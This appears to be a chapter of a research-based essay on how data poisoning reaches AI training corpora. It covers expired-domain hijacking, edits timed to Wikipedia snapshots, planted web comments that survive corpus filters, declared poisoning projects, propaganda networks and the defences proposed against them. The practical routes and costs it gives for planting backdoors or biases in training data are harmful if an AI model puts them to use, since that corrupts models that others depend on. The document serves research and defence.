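The experiments on language models start with the poison already in the corpus. On the open web, an attacker first has to get it there through crawlers, filters and sometimes moderators. Researchers have measured parts of this process, and a few have looked for traces of real attempts.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider with little money could place chosen content in popular datasets. Many large image datasets are only lists of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Site owners rent their domain names, so if one stops paying, someone else can rent the name and serve a different image at the old address, under the old caption.

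In 2022, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the pictures in each of ten such datasets were on expired domains, and older datasets generally had more. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of a dataset cost less than $60 a year. That share of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, is roughly 41,000 pictures. In a test on a private copy, altering 1,000 pictures was enough to make a model misread a chosen picture 60% of the time. Even on the day COYO-700M appeared, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect them.

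The attack affects only people who download a dataset after the domain has changed hands. To count them, Carlini and colleagues rented six expired domains from each dataset, served only error messages, and logged the requests. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. In one dataset of 3.3 million pictures, they found a single domain that had changed owners and now served different images, which were advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could have missed a small attack, because about 175 million of its pictures had changed within months of its release and they inspected only a few thousand of the domains by hand.

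Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes complete copies at fixed times. A false edit made just before an article is copied can therefore stay in that copy permanently, even if a moderator removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records that well-timed edits could have altered the copies of 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

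Six of the datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that stop matching if a file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to the program used for about three quarters of the downloads they saw. But even resizing or recompressing a picture breaks the match. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the dataset mentioned above, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who insists on exact matches therefore loses 1.8 million pictures to stop an attack that nobody has been seen to carry out. Three datasets published after the first version of the paper still came without hashes.

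For Wikipedia, the paper recommends holding each copy back for a day and applying moderators' corrections before release. This would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change in how Wikipedia makes its copies.

### From a web comment to a training corpus

A hash can confirm that a page hasn't changed since somebody indexed it, but it can't detect text planted before then, which is the more common worry for language models. Graf and colleagues, whose experiments with planted company preferences were described earlier, also estimated how often a comment left on somebody else's web page would end up in a training corpus. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in open corpora, and followed planted comments through the tools used to prepare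 one such corpus, Dolma 3.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes as English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so an attacker could reach about twice as many documents through comments as through Wikipedia. This comparison favors the attacker because it assumes a planted comment on every page that has a comment section.

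The first row may also be too high, because strangers may not have been able to post on all of the 3.4% of pages where Graf and colleagues detected comments. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems (23%) accepted comments without an account. If the same share held in the main sample, the final figure would fall to about 0.03%, below Wikipedia's share. But attackers can register accounts, so the true figure may lie between 0.03% and the original estimate.

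Other features of the estimate make the attack look harder than it is. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages, but most of those have no comment section. A comment that gets onto a page has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus. Much of the remaining loss is unrelated to the planted text, since a page in Portuguese fails the English filter whatever its comments contain. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted ones. The filters score whole documents, so one bad paragraph in a decent article has little effect.

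All the injections were simulated. Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in archived copies of pages, and separately posted comments to a private installation of WordPress, the most common comment platform, to check that the text would survive a crawl. No real site's moderators or spam filters could intervene. We can therefore learn much more from the estimate about data pipelines than about how well websites protect themselves, and it covers only one pipeline. I trust the 4% more than the 0.13%, but even the 4% doesn't account for moderation.

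Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they turned out not to be useful to an attacker. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no advertiser's text in any of them. Nearly 93% were empty, because a browser fetches the advertisement only when it runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run it. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but usually with a sealed frame whose contents don't become part of the page's text.

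Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, and this step removes some kinds of poison much better than others. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned pages in the style of an encyclopedia, gibberish planted after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents. Harmful answers survived in 70%, but the meaningless string meant to trigger them survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would have destroyed most of the 250 documents behind the gibberish backdoor but left most of the planted preferences in place. Post-training did roughly the opposite in the larger models, weakening the preferences while a triggered command persisted. The two steps may therefore complement each other, although a trigger made of ordinary words might well survive both.

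### Declared and suspected attempts

Reports of real poisoning often conflate three findings: that someone published the poisoned material, that it entered a training corpus, and that it changed a model. The evidence usually supports only the first, or the first two.

Poison Fountain is an openly declared attempt to poison training data. According to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), the project started in January 2026 and gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of computer code with logic errors. The organisers want to damage AI systems, which they consider a threat to humanity. Landymore cites no evidence that any of this code has entered a training corpus or harmed a model. Making a model worse in general takes far more data than planting a backdoor. Faulty code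 might do more harm than random noise if the same mistakes recur throughout it, but the project would still need many participating sites.

Artists have similar tools. Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, makes changes to pictures that people hardly notice but that can cause an image generator trained on them to associate a word with the wrong content. The researchers demonstrated this on models they trained themselves. It is unknown how many altered pictures have entered commercial training sets or how they have affected the resulting models.

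The best-documented suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. The monitoring company NewsGuard found that they mostly repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025). Researchers suspect the articles are published for software to read, partly because few people seem to read them.

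Some of this material has reached Common Crawl, an archive that developers use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 pages from the network's main English-language site there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl contains around two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it. It would be misleading to compare this number with the 250 documents that produced a backdoor, even though it is 160 times as large, because news articles compete with honest text on many of the same subjects and a secret trigger does not.

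It is still unclear whether the articles changed any model. DFRLab wanted to test whether a model given the opening sentence of an article would produce the rest. It used Llama 3.1 405B, one of the few very large models available without post-training, but that model's training data end in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles were published. DFRLab's statement that the material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" is therefore a prediction.

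The same test on older propaganda gave mixed results. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. DFRLab rightly concludes that being in the archive doesn't guarantee being in the training data. But the failed test doesn't prove that the pages were absent, because models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data. The successful test also doesn't show that the model will repeat the claim about laboratories when someone asks about it.

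Web design also affected, by accident, what Common Crawl collected. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, built websites that load their articles by running code in the reader's browser. Common Crawl stored only empty pages from these sites, so it missed the articles, as it had missed the advertisements. But the firms' press releases were in plain text, and the model could reproduce some of them, including phone numbers.

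### Training data and live search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false claim in an answer may come from a page the system has just read. In the post "Poisoning AI Training Data", the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. According to the post, leading chatbots repeated the ranking within 24 hours. Developers don't retrain and release their models that fast, so the chatbots almost certainly found it through live search.

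The distinction affects the remedy because a developer can block a website from search results at once, but text that a model has already learned stays in its weights. In the experiments described earlier, further training on clean examples weakened several planted behaviours, so DFRLab goes too far in saying that full retraining is the only fix for learned text. Such training is still slower than blocking a website, and somebody has to know what to correct.

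Studies of chatbots and Russian propaganda have produced very different numbers, mostly because their questions differed. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticised that report for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. Its own audit repeatedly tested four chatbots on 13 questions, from locations in Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, often with a warning.

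Nearly all the citations came in reply to narrow questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. The audit attributes them to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. The same weakness made rare words easy to poison in the spam filter. This explanation doesn't rule out manipulation, because an attacker can deliberately choose a neglected subject or invent one.

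GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose such subjects and found far higher rates. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by one sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). These results are worrying for people who rely on chatbots for news about obscure subjects, but they provide little evidence about poisoned training data, because none of the studies separated what the models had learned in training from what they had just looked up.

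### Corruption without an attacker

Governments that control their media can skew training data without trying to influence AI. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared the public corpus CulturaX with Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the proportion ranged from about 3% to 24%.

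Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of them. The others had copied the text or drawn on a common source. Commercial models could also complete between 3% and 10% of distinctive phrases from this material, which suggests that it was in their training data too. Further training on 6,400 scripted articles made an open model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the government about 80% of the time, so there is at least partial evidence for all three findings in this case. But Waight and colleagues note that none of their studies is decisive on its own, and that the mechanism resembles poisoning but does not require intent to poison.

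Removing honest text from a corpus can have the same effect as adding propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) traced state-funded and state-run news outlets in FineWeb, the web corpus mentioned earlier. These outlets' share of English pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, but within that share, pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93%. Much of the latest increase came about because independent broadcasters told crawlers not to collect their pages, while most controlled outlets continued to allow crawling. The effect resembles that of the strong adversary in robust statistics, except that the publishers removed the good examples themselves, for their own reasons.

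The exact percentages depend on how the outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year. Unlike earlier editions, it counts the American broadcaster Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 classification, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

State media make up a large share of the text in languages with little text online. They supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, compared with 0.2% of Chinese pages. An average over a whole multilingual corpus would hide this difference. Developers who remove state media from the data for a small language may also remove much of its best-edited text.

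Ordinary labelling mistakes are common even in the datasets that researchers use to compare models. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had people review them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and about 6% for ImageNet.

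If CIFAR-10's training labels are as unreliable as its test labels, about 270 of the 50,000 are wrong. That is far more than the nine arbitrary changes at which the best partition vote's certified accuracy fell to 50%. The version for label errors could withstand 392 changed labels, so these mistakes would not change its correct answers for half of the test pictures. Label errors also make it harder to compare classifiers. When two ImageNet classifiers differ by one percentage point, a 6% error rate in the labels leaves doubt about which is better.

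### What rules ask for and what developers disclose

Official guidance focuses on where data come from and whether anyone has altered them. NIST's voluntary 2025 taxonomy recommends that dataset providers publish cryptographic hashes and that users check them, as Carlini and colleagues proposed. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued joint guidance on AI data security with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations record the origin of their data in a signed log that nobody can rewrite, verify data before using them, and attach hashes to raw data. It also warns about expired domains and edits timed to be captured in a snapshot.

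These steps protect a dataset against later tampering. They would not have stopped a planted comment or a propaganda article, because that text was already on the page when the crawler copied it. A record of origin helps against such text only if someone can judge which origins to trust. Graf and colleagues suggest treating readers' comments separately from the main text, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to flag text that outsiders have added.

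Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. The article doesn't set a maximum contamination rate or prescribe a test, so providers could comply in very different ways. They could not meet a demand for proof of robustness at present, because so few certificates exist for large models.

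Developers' public documents give outsiders little to check. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe broad categories of training data and mention deduplication and classification as cleaning methods. Readers can't tell from them whether anyone searched for planted documents or what any search found. Because the exact composition of commercial models' training data is unknown, Waight and colleagues had to infer what was in it from the phrases the models could complete.

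Some open projects disclose more about how they filter data, which lets readers see and dispute their choices. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual European model, reports that its developers filtered Russian-language data to reduce state propaganda. They also filtered by topic, reasoning that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so the available text doesn't reflect what people there think.

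Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the 250-document study, told Fortune (2025) that companies should treat data the way manufacturers treat parts from suppliers, with closer checks on sources and more testing after training. Open corpora let outsiders do some of this checking. An early audit of Common Crawl covered only 1% of its files for lack of computing power. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* describes an index for searching FineWeb for problematic content. Such an index can find every copy of a known slogan or every page from a known site, but to find a backdoor, an auditor would have to guess the trigger.
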